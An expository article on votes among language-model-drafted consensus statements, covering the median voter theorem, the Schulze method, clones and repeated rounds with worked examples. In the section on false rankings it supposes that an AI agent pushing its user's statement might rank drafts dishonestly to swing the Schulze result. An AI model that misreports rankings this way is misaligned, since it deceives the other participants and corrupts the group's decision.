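# Language-model statement generators as election candidates: do their drafts converge on the median voter and on vague wording?

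## Consensus statements, votes between them, and the spatial model of voting

A consensus statement is a short text that a group adopts as its shared position on a question, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. Groups have usually written these statements themselves, sometimes with the help of a human mediator. Recently, researchers have used language models, programs that produce text from a prompt, to draft them. A model can write dozens of versions in a few minutes, so the group needs a way to choose between them. Several systems use a vote.

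When a group votes between drafts of a statement, the drafts compete like candidates in an election. Economists and political scientists have studied for almost a century how elections shape candidates' positions, and one of their best-known results is that majority contests favour the middle. This raises the question of whether voting pushes machine-written statements towards the middle of the group's opinions, and whether it also pushes them towards wording that commits the group to very little.

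### The drafting loop

Most of these systems follow roughly the same loop. Participants give their opinions in their own words. A generator (a language model or an AI agent running on one) reads the opinions and writes several candidate statements, called the candidate pool. Voters rank the statements, and a voting rule picks a winner from the rankings. Participants then criticise the winner or edit their opinions, the generator writes new statements, and voters rank those. One pass through drafting, ranking and selecting is called a round.

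Language models can also act as the voters. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that the language models in such systems often both write the collective statements and predict how each participant would rate them, and that these predictions help to pick the winner. The Habermas Machine, Google DeepMind's mediator for human groups, works this way. On Habermolt, a public platform, AI agents write and rank the statements for users who are absent. Some systems use a language model's judgement instead of a voting rule. In one selection method from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model is given 20 statements and the rankings of 20 sampled voters, and is prompted for the best bridging statement. Theorems about elections don't apply directly to this method.

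Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, define a candidate statement as an agent-written text that competes to become the consensus. Theorems about elections can apply to such statements because they require a set of options, voters who can compare them, and a rule, and the options don't have to be people or want office. Unlike a politician who moves to the centre, however, a draft has no past record. Running for office is also expensive, whereas a generator can add another draft at almost no cost, which theorists call free entry. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, consider deliberation categorically different from ordinary voting for a related reason: the alternatives arise and change during the process itself. The result therefore depends heavily on who writes the drafts and which drafts reach the pool.

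### Five voters on a line

The simplest theory places voters and candidates on a line. Suzuki and Vetta (2020), in *How Many Freemasons Are There?*, trace this spatial model to Harold Hotelling, who studied how two firms divide a market of customers spread along a line and noticed that two political parties have an incentive to converge. Duncan Black turned this observation into a theorem, and Anthony Downs formalized the spatial model in 1957.

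The line runs from 0, meaning no charge for drivers, to 1, meaning €10 a day. Five residents have favourite positions at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, or charges of €1, €3, €5, €7 and €9. Of any two drafts, each resident prefers the one nearer their favourite position. Such preferences are single-peaked, which means that every voter has one favourite point and likes a draft less the further it lies from that point on either side. The resident at 0.5 is the median voter, with two residents on each side.

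If a draft at 0.5 runs against a draft at 0.7, the residents at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 prefer the first because they are below the halfway point of 0.6, and it wins three votes to two. A candidate that wins every head-to-head contest is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet. According to Black's median voter theorem, as Flanigan and Volić state it, if voters have single-peaked preferences on one line, the median voter's top choice beats every other candidate head to head.

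The pool need not contain a draft exactly at the median. Suppose it holds three drafts, at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.80. The draft at 0.45 beats each of the others three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, but only one resident ranks it first. The other two drafts have two first places each, so a plurality vote, which counts only first places, would tie them and put the Condorcet winner last.

The choice of voting rule can change who wins. Flanigan and Volić give an example with eleven voters and four candidates in which the same ballots produce three different winners. Candidate A is the Condorcet winner. Candidate B wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each place in the ranking. Candidate C wins under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots. The example was constructed to make this point, so it is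 weak evidence of how often rules disagree in practice. In a database of about 3,000 real ranked-ballot elections, instant-runoff and Condorcet methods pick the same winner more than 99% of the time.

The survey also describes two simulation studies with different results. With idealised voters, Condorcet methods elect centrists more often than instant-runoff voting does. Most of that difference disappeared once the modellers added incomplete ballots, abstention and errors about where the candidates stand. AI agents that rank the whole pool of drafts are closer to idealised voters in completing their ballots and not abstaining, but they can still misjudge where a draft stands or what their user thinks of it.

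A single line is a strong assumption, since a statement about a driving charge may also deal with exemptions, the starting date and how to use the money. Suzuki and Vetta note that with two dimensions a Condorcet winner may not exist, even if every voter prefers the nearest option. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, which the voting rule needs some way to resolve.

### The Schulze method

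Both the Habermas Machine and Habermolt use the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze proposed in 1997. It is Condorcet-consistent, meaning that it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. As Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, defines it, the procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of drafts X and Y, count the voters who rank X above Y and the voters who rank Y above X.
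2. Find the strongest path from X to Y and the strongest path back. A path is a chain of drafts in which each link is one head-to-head comparison, and a path is only as strong as its weakest link. If all voters rank all drafts without ties, the strength of the link from X to Y is simply the number of voters who prefer X to Y.
3. X defeats Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X. A draft that no other draft defeats wins.

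In a constructed example, nine voters rank three drafts, A, B and C. Four rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

| Pair | Head-to-head votes | Strongest path from first to second | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6–3 | A→B, strength 6 | B→C→A, strength 5 |
| B and C | 7–2 | B→C, strength 7 | C→A→B, strength 5 |
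| A and C | 4–5 | A→B→C, strength 6 | C→A, strength 5 |

A wins, although it loses to C head to head, because the majority for C over A is the narrowest of the three and the method in effect disregards it.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the Schulze method elects it, so there is no need to compare paths. The Condorcet winner beats every other draft directly, while any path back to it must end with a draft that loses to it, so no path back can be as strong. For the five residents on the line, the method therefore returns the draft nearest to 0.5.

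Ties are a problem in small groups. If five voters with strict rankings produce a cycle over three drafts, either all three majorities are 3–2, or two are 3–2 and one is 4–1. The weakest majority is therefore never unique, so there is no unique winner. In one such case that Schulze works through, his tie-breaking procedure, which draws ballots at random, gives two of the three candidates a 50% chance each.

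### Clones

A generator asked for ten drafts may well return several that differ only in phrasing. Voting theorists call a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them.

Clones can change the result of a vote. Suppose a near-copy of the draft at 0.80 is added at 0.82 to the earlier example, which had drafts at 0.25, 0.45 and 0.80. All five residents rank the near-copy next to the original. In a plurality vote, the residents at 0.7 and 0.9 now split between the two, so the draft at 0.25, which had tied for first with the draft at 0.80, wins outright. Condorcet methods are not always safe from clones either. Schulze cites a complaint by Nicolaus Tideman that clones can be used to manipulate an older Condorcet method, the Simpson–Kramer rule.

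A voting rule is independent of clones if, when a set of clones replaces one candidate, at least one clone wins if and only if the original candidate did, and every other candidate keeps the same status. Schulze proves that his method has this property. A rule is monotonic if a candidate is never harmed when voters move it up in their rankings. According to *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024), Schulze's method is one of very few rules with both properties, and the only other well-established one is Ranked Pairs.

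Schulze also proves a related result about weak candidates. If every draft in a leading set beats every draft outside it, adding another draft that loses to every member of the set leaves the winners unchanged. Adding many copies or many such losing drafts therefore does not change the winning position. A draft closer to the median than the current winner can still change the result, because it is not a clone of any existing draft in the relevant sense and may win.

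### In what sense a generator is strategic

In the models of Hotelling and Downs, candidates choose positions to win. A language model has no career to advance, so describing its drafts as "strategic" requires some care.

Training can produce strategic drafts. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a generator trained for agreement. A separate reward model takes in the question, one person's opinion and a candidate consensus, and scores the candidate. The developers judged drafts partly by the proportion of participants who agreed, and partly by whether every participant at least somewhat agreed. A generator trained this way doesn't have to reason about rivals, because its drafts lean towards whatever earned approval before. Broad approval is a different target from winning majority contests, though, and a draft that everybody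 mildly accepts may do better on approval than in those contests.

A prompt can also give an agent the aim of winning, for example by telling it to write the winning statement. Low and colleagues see a risk even without such an instruction, because an agent writing a statement on their platform is trying both to express its user's view and to beat the other statements, and the second aim may distort the first. Published prompts differ in what they request. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* asks for a reasonable middle ground in its selection prompt, while *Generative Social Choice* (2025) uses a drafting prompt that requires one clear stance with a very high level of detail and forbids summary-style language. These prompts would probably produce different sorts of text, so a result about one generator may not carry over to another.

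As the number of drafts grows, the winners may approach the median even if the generator doesn't aim for it. If a generator places its drafts uniformly at random on the line from 0 to 1 and the five residents vote, the draft nearest to 0.5 wins. With *n* drafts, the winner's expected distance from 0.5 is 1/(2(*n*+1)), which is 0.25 for one draft, 0.10 for four and 0.025 for nineteen. This calculation assumes that drafts can land anywhere on the line. If the generator only writes drafts around 0.8, the winner will also be around 0.8.

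Experiments with real text give mixed evidence on whether choosing from more drafts improves the result. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a test with a small language model, Gemma 2 9B, on questions with fewer than five opinions each. One method, which kept the best of *N* drafts, scored better on a measure called egalitarian perplexity as *N* grew, with little further gain beyond 20 drafts. A method in the style of the Habermas Machine showed no clear improvement with more candidates. More drafts seem to help only if the selection method makes use of them. Egalitarian perplexity doesn't measure a statement's position on a line or its vagueness, so the test doesn't settle whether selection changes either one.

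### Three separate claims

No published theorem or experiment appears to address all three of these questions together: whether repeated votes between machine-written drafts settle on one text, whether that text is centrist, and whether it is bland.

The median claim is that winning statements move towards the median voter's position. The vagueness claim is that they become less committal, meaning that they rule out less. The repetition claim is that further rounds strengthen both tendencies.

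Convergence on the median voter does not imply vague wording. "The charge should be €5 a day" is exactly at the median of the five residents and rules out every other amount, while "The charge should be somewhere between €1 and €9" is centred on the same point but rules out very little. A statement can also be vague and off-centre, like "the charge should be at least €6". The spatial model treats each draft as a point, so the median voter theorem alone cannot support a conclusion about vagueness. That would require a second quantity, such as the range of policies a statement allows, and an account of how voters judge that range. They might welcome the room for interpretation, or they might fear what others will do with it.

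The claim about repetition also needs separate evidence for position and for commitment. If the first pool already contains a draft at 0.5, later rounds cannot improve on that position, but the wording could still change. Even for position, more voting need not produce more convergence. Suzuki and Vetta cite an older finding that the order in which candidates come up in a sequence of elections can fundamentally change the final outcome.

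## Why a majority contest with open entry favours the median position

Two separate mechanisms can bring the winning statement to the median. Writers may move their drafts towards the centre to win, as sellers do in Hotelling's model and parties do in Downs's. Alternatively, the vote may pick the most central draft from whatever drafts are in the pool, which is the case Black's theorem covers.

### Sellers, parties and motions

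*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) describes two sellers on a street with evenly spaced customers, who pay the shop's price plus the cost of carrying the goods home. If the first seller's location is fixed, the second earns most by setting up as close to the first as possible, on the side with more street, because everyone on that side is then nearer to the second shop. This is bad for customers, because two shops in the middle leave some people half a street away. If the shops were a quarter and three-quarters of the way along, nobody would be more than a quarter of the street from one.

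Hotelling thought the same pull made the Republican and Democratic platforms alike. He also complained that candidates give ambiguous answers for fear of losing votes, but his model contains only locations, so it does not represent ambiguity.

D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) later challenged the economic part of the argument. Their paper, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, set out to show that the principle of minimum differentiation, as based on Hotelling's paper, is invalid. But Hotelling's sellers choose prices as well as locations, while drafts have no price, and the result for voting has its own proof.

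Downs, in *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), applied the street model to politics, using a scale from 0 to 100 with parties starting at 25 and 75. If most voters are near the middle, both parties move towards 50. Each loses some voters at its own extreme, who abstain because the parties now seem too alike, but it gains more in the centre. If most voters are near the two ends, the parties move apart, because moving to the centre would lose them more voters than it gained. So even in Downs's account, convergence depends on where the voters are and on who abstains.

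Black's 1948 article was about committees. According to *Duncan Black*, Vlek's (2009) lecture slides on the article, Black was looking for the Condorcet winner among the motions put to the vote. Vlek gives the legal school-leaving age, which is a number, as an example of a question on which preferences are likely to be single-peaked. A daily charge for drivers is similar.

Black took the motions as given, writing "We do not inquire into the genesis of the motions" (quoted in an online forum post, *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*). This is a large omission for machine-written statements, because his theorem identifies the winner in a given pool but gives no reason to expect that the pool contains any central statements.

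### A short proof

Take an odd number of voters, *n*, and let *m* be the median voter's favourite position. Suppose a draft at *m* runs against a draft at *x*, to the left of *m*.

1. The median voter and everyone to the right of the median have their favourite positions at *m* or beyond it.
2. For each of these voters, going from *x* to *m* means going towards their favourite position without passing it. Their preferences are single-peaked, so they prefer *m* to *x*.
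3. There are at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them, which is a majority, so the draft at *m* wins.

The same argument applies in reverse to drafts to the right of *m*, so a draft at the median beats every other draft. With an even number of voters, the two middle positions can tie, and Black left it to the committee's chair to break the tie.

The proof uses only the order of positions on the line, so how strongly anyone feels doesn't matter. If voters also judge drafts purely by distance, a stronger result holds: of any two drafts, the one nearer the median wins. Börgers, Boghosian and colleagues (2023) prove this in *A blue sky bifurcation in the dynamics of political candidates*. Suppose the median is at 0 and the two candidates are at *ℓ* and *r*, with *ℓ* to the left of *r*. Voters divide at the midpoint, (*ℓ* + *r*)/2, and the left candidate wins if the midpoint is above 0, because more than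 half of the voters are then to its left. Since *r* − *ℓ* is positive, the midpoint is above 0 exactly when (*r* + *ℓ*)(*r* − *ℓ*), or *r*² − *ℓ*², is positive, which means *r* is further from 0 than *ℓ* is.

Assuming that residents judge drafts by distance alone is stronger than assuming that their preferences have a single peak. A resident whose favourite charge is €5 might mind overpaying more than underpaying, and so prefer €3 to €6. If enough residents feel this way and no draft is exactly at the median, the draft nearest the median can lose. The winner will still be either the closest draft below the median or the closest one above it. Each of these beats every draft further out on its own side, and whichever wins the contest between the two also beats all the others.

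### Open entry under plurality

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and three drafts compete, at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The middle draft is the first choice only of voters between 0.475 and 0.525.

| Contest | Draft at 0.45 | Draft at 0.50 | Draft at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices among all three | 47.5% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 0.50 against 0.45 | 47.5% | 52.5% | – |
| 0.50 against 0.55 | – | 52.5% | 47.5% |

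The middle draft is the Condorcet winner, yet it comes last in a plurality vote, as in the earlier example with five residents. A draft between two others receives a vote share equal to half the gap between them, so with neighbours at 0.49 and 0.51 it would receive 1%. Instant-runoff voting would eliminate it first. The Borda count elects it here, but additional entrants can make it lose. Against four drafts at 0.55, 0.56, 0.57 and 0.58, the draft at 0.50 wins every head-to-head contest but loses the Borda count, averaging 2.13 points per voter to the 2.155 of the draft at 0.55.

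Writers who can see each other's drafts will respond to a squeeze like this. Their responses may or may not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of positions from which nobody can do better by moving alone. Bhaskar and Pyne (2024), in *Equilibrium Computation in the Hotelling-Downs Model of Spatial Competition*, summarise the known results for candidates who want as many first choices as possible. Two candidates both move to the median. With three, an equilibrium exists only for very special distributions of voters.

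The example above shows why three drafts don't reach a stable arrangement. The writer of the squeezed draft can replace it with one at 0.56 and collect 44.5% of first choices. This leaves the draft at 0.55 with 5.5%, so its writer has a reason to move. Downs described the same endless process among three firms, with the middle one repeatedly leaping to the outside. He thought political parties would avoid it because voters would distrust a party that jumped over its neighbour. A generator has no ideological record, so this reason for expecting stability doesn't apply to it.

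With more than three candidates, there may be an equilibrium in which nobody is at the median. The lecture *Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Voting Rules* gives a single equilibrium for four or five candidates, with the candidates in different positions, and infinitely many for six or more. This count presumably assumes evenly spread voters, since Bhaskar and Pyne note that in general an equilibrium may not exist. They also report an error in Eaton and Lipsey's published conditions for an equilibrium. The four-candidate case is easy to check by hand, however. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two drafts at 0.25 and two at 0.75 receive 25% each, and no writer can gain by moving one of them.

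The threat of a newcomer can also keep drafts away from the median. If two drafts are both at 0.50 and a third enters at 0.51, the third gets 49.5% of first choices and the first two share the rest. If the two drafts are instead at 0.25 and 0.75, a newcomer gets 25% if it enters anywhere between them and less if it enters outside them, so at least one of the original drafts always gets more.

Osborne (1993) studied candidates who can choose whether to run. If each would rather stay out than enter and lose, then for almost any distribution of voters the plurality contest has no equilibrium in pure strategies, where every candidate makes a definite choice instead of randomising. This assumption fits politicians better than generators, which lose almost nothing when a draft fails. Still, plurality gives little reason to expect a central outcome once entry is open.

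### Head-to-head counts remove the squeeze

Most research on where candidates position themselves has considered only plurality voting. *Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Voting Rules* credits Cox's work from 1987 and 1990 with the first model that systematically compared different voting rules. The rule matters a great deal here because a candidate can be squeezed between rivals when only first places count.

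A Condorcet-consistent rule compares the drafts at 0.50 and 0.45 by counting how many voters rank each above the other. Adding a draft at 0.55 doesn't change that count. The new draft takes first places from the draft at 0.50, but the voters who now rank 0.55 first still rank 0.50 above 0.45. The draft at 0.50 therefore wins the election, with 52.5% of the vote against each of the other two.

Grofman points out in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority* that deleting other alternatives does not change which one is the Condorcet winner. Adding an alternative can change it, but only if the new alternative beats or ties the existing winner head to head. The median voter theorem rules this out for a winner at the median, however many alternatives enter. If the winner is not at the median, an entrant nearer the median can replace it, but under distance-based preferences an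 entrant further away cannot.

The voting rule also changes the incentives for a generator that tries to win. Three drafts at the median are not an equilibrium under plurality, because moving one of them slightly to the side would raise its share from a third to almost a half. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, the draft that moved would lose to the two that stayed. If the winning draft is away from the median, the writer of any losing draft can win by moving to the median. In any equilibrium between two or more writers who care only about winning, the winning draft is therefore at the median.

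This result depends on somebody writing a central draft, which open entry allows but doesn't guarantee. It also requires positions on the issue to fall along a single dimension; Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note in *Aggregation and Social Choice* that it does not extend to elections in which candidates differ in more than one.

### A majority of 51%

The median voter may hold an extreme position. Suppose 51% of residents want no charge for drivers, at 0 on the line, and 49% want a charge of €10 a day, at 1. The median voter is then at 0. A draft at 0 beats a draft at 0.5 by 51% to 49%, and it beats a draft at 0.01 by the same margin. The draft at 0, the majority's first choice, is therefore the Condorcet winner.

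A charge of €5 would lose this vote, though many people would consider it the natural compromise. Whether it is better for the group depends on how disappointment grows with the distance between a resident's position and the winning statement. If disappointment is proportional to distance, it averages 0.49 with no charge and 0.50 with a €5 charge, so the majority's position of no charge is slightly better. If it grows with the square of the distance, the averages are 0.49 and 0.25, and the compromise is much better. The result of a majority contest doesn't reflect how disappointed voters would be, because each voter's ranking counts equally however much is at stake for them.

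The outcome is also unstable, because the winner moves from one end of the line to the other if two residents in every hundred change sides. In a group with many people near the centre, the same change would hardly move the median. The claim that voting makes statements moderate therefore depends partly on how the group's opinions are distributed, and it is weakest for divided groups, which probably need a consensus statement most.

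If no draft is at 0 or 1, the result will look more moderate. From a pool with drafts at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the 51% would elect the draft at 0.2. This moderation comes from the generator, and the vote still picks the draft closest to the majority's end.

### False rankings

Black assumed that members vote according to their real preferences. Vlek notes that when preferences are single-peaked, no voter or group can get a motion they like better adopted by voting differently. This holds if the committee adopts only a motion that beats all the others. The following constructed example shows why the result needs qualifying for the Schulze method, which also picks a winner when majority preferences form a cycle.

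A hundred voters rank three drafts at positions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with 49 voters at 0.2, 20 at 0.5 and 31 at 0.9. If they rank honestly, the draft at 0.5 is the Condorcet winner, beating the draft at 0.2 by 51 votes to 49 and the draft at 0.9 by 69 to 31. If the 49 voters at 0.2 falsely rank 0.5 last, the draft at 0.9 beats 0.5 by 80 to 20, while 0.2 beats 0.9 by 69 to 31 and 0.5 still beats 0.2 by 51 to 49. The 51 to 49 majority is the weakest in this cycle, so the Schulze method in effect disregards it and elects the draft at 0.2.

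To do this, the group needs a good idea of how everyone else will vote, and it risks electing 0.9 if it misjudges. Human participants in a small deliberation would rarely attempt it. An AI agent trying to get its user's statement adopted might, especially if it can see earlier rankings. The median result therefore depends on agents ranking drafts honestly as well as accurately.

### Voters who stay at home

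The proof also assumes that everyone votes. Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, instead give each voter a private cost of voting, so that a voter votes only if the preferred candidate is closer than the rival by more than that cost. Two candidates who each maximise their share of the electorate then take different positions. If costs are uniformly distributed and the electorate is symmetric and not too uneven, standing at the first and third quartiles of the electorate is an equilibrium.

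An example with voters and voting costs both spread evenly from 0 to 1 shows why the candidates stay there. The candidates stand at 0.25 and 0.75. Every voter to the left of 0.25 is closer to the left candidate by 0.5, so the half whose voting costs are below 0.5 turn out, giving that candidate 12.5% of the electorate. Voters between 0.25 and the centre add 6.25%. If the left candidate moves to 0.35, more voters lie to the candidate's left, but only 40% of them vote because the candidates are closer together. The candidate's total falls from 18.75% to 18%.

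Wolf and Meir show that the separation depends on how sharply turnout responds, proportionally, to the difference between the candidates, rather than on low turnout itself. Some cost distributions produce both lower turnout and less polarisation.

Their result concerns where candidates choose to stand. Costly voting matters less when the drafts already exist and the question is which one wins. Under their assumptions, a draft at the median should still not lose any head-to-head contest. Suppose its rival is further to the right. Voters at or to the left of the median are closer to the median draft by the full distance between the two drafts, while voters who prefer the rival are closer to it by at most that distance. If voting costs do not vary with position, turnout among voters at or to the left of the median, who make up at least half the electorate, is at least as high as among the rival's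 supporters. This inference covers only the cost of voting, and it could fail if people on one side found voting harder.

Abstention is a greater problem when voters stay at home because even the better draft is far from what they want. Wolf and Meir call this alienation and find that it is the strongest polarising force in their model. Suppose 40% of voters are at 0, 15% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. With full turnout, a draft at 0.5 beats a draft at 1 by 55% to 45%. If half of the voters at 0 abstain, the draft at 0.5 loses, with 35% of all voters against 45%.

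A small change in voters' loyalty can abruptly change a candidate's strategy. In one of the simulations by Börgers and colleagues, with a polarised electorate, a candidate on the left moves all the way to the rival's position when the loyalty parameter is 3.80, but stays on the left when it is 3.78.

Neither kind of abstention can occur in the count if every agent must rank the whole pool. Ranking takes an agent almost no effort, and a statement that its user finds remote still gets a place in the order. The full-turnout theorem is therefore the right one for such a system. However, someone who dislikes every draft may still drop out before the count, by no longer updating their agent or by never joining, and the median is then the median of those who remain. Dropout is a greater risk when humans do the ranking themselves, particularly if they are asked to come back for several rounds.

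### Evidence from human candidates

Wolf and Meir say that studies of real elections repeatedly find divergence, and cite work on both houses of the US Congress. This counts against full convergence, but candidates may still move part of the way. Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2023) tested for such movement directly in *Keep your Enemies Closer*, using about 9,000 campaign websites of candidates for the US House of Representatives from 2002 to 2016 and the manifestos of 57,000 candidates in French parliamentary and local elections from 1958 to 2022. They placed each text on a left–right scale according to how often each side uses its words.

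In both countries, candidates face different competition in the first round than in the last. After the primaries, Democratic platforms moved toward the centre by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the platforms are spread) and Republican ones by 0.42. This fits the theory, but candidates may also have moved because they learnt something during the campaign or gained more freedom from their party.

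The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, to isolate how leaders respond to their opponent. They took French elections in which the second and third candidates had almost the same number of first-round votes, so it was close to chance which of them faced the leader in the runoff. Leaders moved more towards rivals who narrowly qualified than towards those who narrowly missed out, as they would if they were responding to their actual opponent. The change in ideological similarity was 0.46 standard deviations larger for the opponent who qualified. A centrist leader tended to move left against a left-wing opponent and right against a right-wing one.

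For the United States, the same test found no significant ideological effect. The American Economic Association's *Moving toward the center* (2025), a summary of the published version, attributes this to polarisation and reports that American politicians rarely move towards their opponent's ideology. The working paper's explanation is that the test usually can't detect a move towards the centre. A Republican who makes one usually remains to the right of both the winner and the runner-up of the Democratic primary, and so gets closer to both by the same amount. The inward shift after the primaries suggests that such moves do happen.

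American candidates adjusted the complexity of their language to their opponent's. On an index that combines ideology, complexity, topics and overall textual similarity, candidates converged by 0.41 standard deviations in the United States and 0.30 in France. The complexity score covers syntax, vocabulary and concepts. It does not measure how much a statement commits a candidate to, because a simple sentence can rule out a great deal.

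This is good evidence that people who write platforms respond to a known opponent when they want to win. A generator that is given rival drafts and told to win is in a similar position, but it might move further because it has no convictions or party to hold it back. A generator given only the participants' opinions has no opponent to respond to, so any convergence would have to come from its training, its prompt or the vote itself.

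## What repeated rounds do, on one issue and on several

On a single issue, repeated rounds move the winner towards the median voter's position, as long as each vote includes the previous winner and the generator keeps producing varied drafts. On two or more issues, usually no draft beats all the others, so repeated rounds can keep replacing the winner indefinitely. Both results cover only the positions that drafts take, not how vague their wording is.

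### A generator that aims at nothing

The earlier formula for the winner's average distance from the median assumes *k* drafts scattered uniformly between 0 and 1 and a median of 0.5. For any distance *d* up to 0.5, a single draft lies further than *d* from the median with probability 1 − 2*d*. The winner lies further than *d* only if all *k* drafts do, which has probability (1 − 2*d*)^*k*. Integrating this over *d* from 0 to 0.5 gives an average distance of 1/(2(*k* + 1)), which is 0.10 for 4 drafts, 0.029 for 16 and 0.008 for 64. For a driving charge between €0 and €10, these distances are €1, 29 cents and 8 cents.

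If every pool includes the previous winner, the winner after several rounds is the draft nearest the median voter of all those written so far. Four rounds of 4 drafts therefore do as well on average as one round of 16, and 16 rounds of 4 do as well as one round of 64. If each round instead uses only new drafts, the winner's average distance from the median voter stays at 0.10 however many rounds there are.

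Most of the improvement comes in the early rounds. Each round is equally likely to have produced the draft nearest the median so far, so round *t* replaces the winner with probability 1/*t*, or 1/2 in the second round and 1/10 in the tenth. A group that stops as soon as a winner survives a round would need 2.7 rounds on average. With four drafts per round, its final statement would be 0.045 from the median on average.

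The generator in this example does not learn between rounds, so its drafts are as scattered in the last round as in the first, and all the selection comes from the vote.

Writers who deliberately chase votes may do worse. Börgers and colleagues model two candidates who gradually move in whichever direction gains votes, each at their own speed. If everyone votes, the two meet at a point that depends only on where they start and how fast each moves. Two drafts that start at 0.2 and 0.8, with the left one moving twice as fast, meet at 0.6, wherever the median is. The model stops there, but in an open pool with the median at 0.5, a third draft at 0.5 would beat both.

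### Copying earlier winners

A generator that can see earlier winners may imitate them. *Replicating Electoral Success* (Tomlinson, Namjoshi and colleagues, 2024) models imitation with many elections in each generation. Each election has *k* candidates, and each candidate copies the position of a randomly chosen winner from the previous generation. Voters' positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the candidate with the most first-choice votes wins.

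With two, three or four candidates per election, the candidates converge on the centre from any symmetric starting distribution that has no concentrations at single points and includes some candidates near the centre, but with five or more they don't. An exact formula for two candidates shows that the share of winners outside any central interval is squared with each generation. If candidates start out evenly spread from 0 to 1, 80% of them are outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and after four generations 2.8% of winners are.

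The squeeze on middle candidates explains why five candidates behave differently. Once all the candidates are between 0.25 and 0.75, a candidate with rivals on both sides gets less than a quarter of the vote, while the leftmost and rightmost each get more than a quarter, so only those two can win. With *k* candidates, one exactly at the centre is leftmost or rightmost only if all its rivals are on one side, which has probability (1/2)^(*k*−2). In this situation, each generation multiplies the density of candidates at the centre by *k* times that probability, a factor of 3/2 for three candidates, 1 for four and 5/8 for five.

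In simulations with five to seven candidates, positions tended to gather around 0.25 and 0.75. This pattern persisted when 1% of candidates took random positions and when voters were unevenly spread. Larger copying errors could change it, and with enough copying error even six candidates formed a single central cluster.

These results are for plurality voting. Tomlinson and colleagues remark that Condorcet methods, which include the Schulze method, are much less interesting in their one-dimensional model because the candidate nearest the median always wins. A winner can therefore fall outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 only if every candidate does. With five candidates, the share outside the interval drops from 80% to 33% after one generation and to 0.4% after two. Adding candidates speeds up convergence under these methods, whereas it prevents convergence under plurality.

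The choice of which drafts to copy also matters less under head-to-head ranking than under plurality. The plurality simulations with three and four candidates no longer converged when candidates copied either of the top two instead of the winner. With three drafts ranked by head-to-head results, copying the top two only slows convergence. The share outside the central interval falls from 80% to 70% in the first generation, whereas it falls to 51% if the generator copies only winners.

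A single group, however, has only one winner per round to copy from, rather than the winners of thousands of parallel elections. A generator that copied this winner exactly would fill the next pool with identical drafts, and the position would stay where the first round left it. To make further progress, the generator has to vary what it copies. On one issue, small variations are enough, because voters keep any draft that is nearer the median and reject the rest.

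### When the voters move too

Participants may also change their minds after reading the winning statement. *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (Mukherjee, 2026) models repeated elections in which each voter moves part of the way towards the winner. If everyone moves by the same fraction and nothing else affects opinions, disagreement shrinks at the same rate under every voting rule, even if the winner is extreme.

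The rule matters once distant voters respond differently from near ones. Mukherjee derives a guarantee that disagreement will shrink, which is stronger the closer the winner is to the voter furthest from it. The median is often a poor choice by this standard. With voters at 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the median is 0.85, which is 0.85 from the voter at 0, while a statement at 0.5 is within 0.5 of everyone. But the guarantee is only a bound, so it doesn't prove that the median winner would leave the group more divided.

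In *The Dynamics of Locally Adaptive Parties*, Miller and Stadler model two parties that adjust their platforms step by step. Voting is probabilistic, so voters don't always choose the nearer party. The platforms settle on another kind of centre, the mean of the voters' favourite positions, weighted by strength. With equal weights, the mean in Mukherjee's example is 0.675. AI agents that misjudge drafts at random probably resemble these voters more than Black's, but the result applies to platforms that adapt, not to a vote between fixed drafts.

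Convergence is harder to interpret when voters' opinions also move. Suppose the winning statement is at 0.7, the median voter is at 0.5, and every voter moves a fifth of the way towards the statement. The new median is 0.54, so the gap narrows from 0.20 to 0.16 even though the statement hasn't changed. A study would have to compare the drafts with participants' initial opinions to find out whether the drafts moved towards the voters.

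Convergence on the centre also depends on majority rule. Suzuki and Vetta describe an earlier result about a club that considers two random applicants in each round and admits one only if every member prefers that applicant to the other. On a line from 0 to 1, applicants admitted in later rounds are probably close to one of the ends. Members all prefer the same applicant only if they are all on the same side of the midpoint between the two applicants. Once the members are spread out, this happens only if both applicants are near the same end.

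### Two issues and three residents

Suppose the statement also has to say what share of the centre's parking spaces the city should remove. Each position is then a pair of numbers from 0 to 1. The first is the charge, where 0 means €0 and 1 means €10, and the second is the share of spaces removed. Resident A wants neither measure and is at (0, 0). Resident B wants a €10 charge and no spaces removed, which is (1, 0). Resident C wants no charge and all the spaces removed, which is (0, 1). Given two drafts, each resident prefers the one nearer their own position.

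The group starts with the average of the three positions, about (0.33, 0.33). In each vote, a new draft runs against the last winner.

| Last winner | New draft | Who prefers the new draft |
|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.5) | B and C |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1) | A and B |
| (0.4, 0.1) | (0, 0.4) | A and C |
| (0, 0.4) | (0.59, 0.99) | B and C |
| (0.59, 0.99) | (0.33, 0.33) | A and B |

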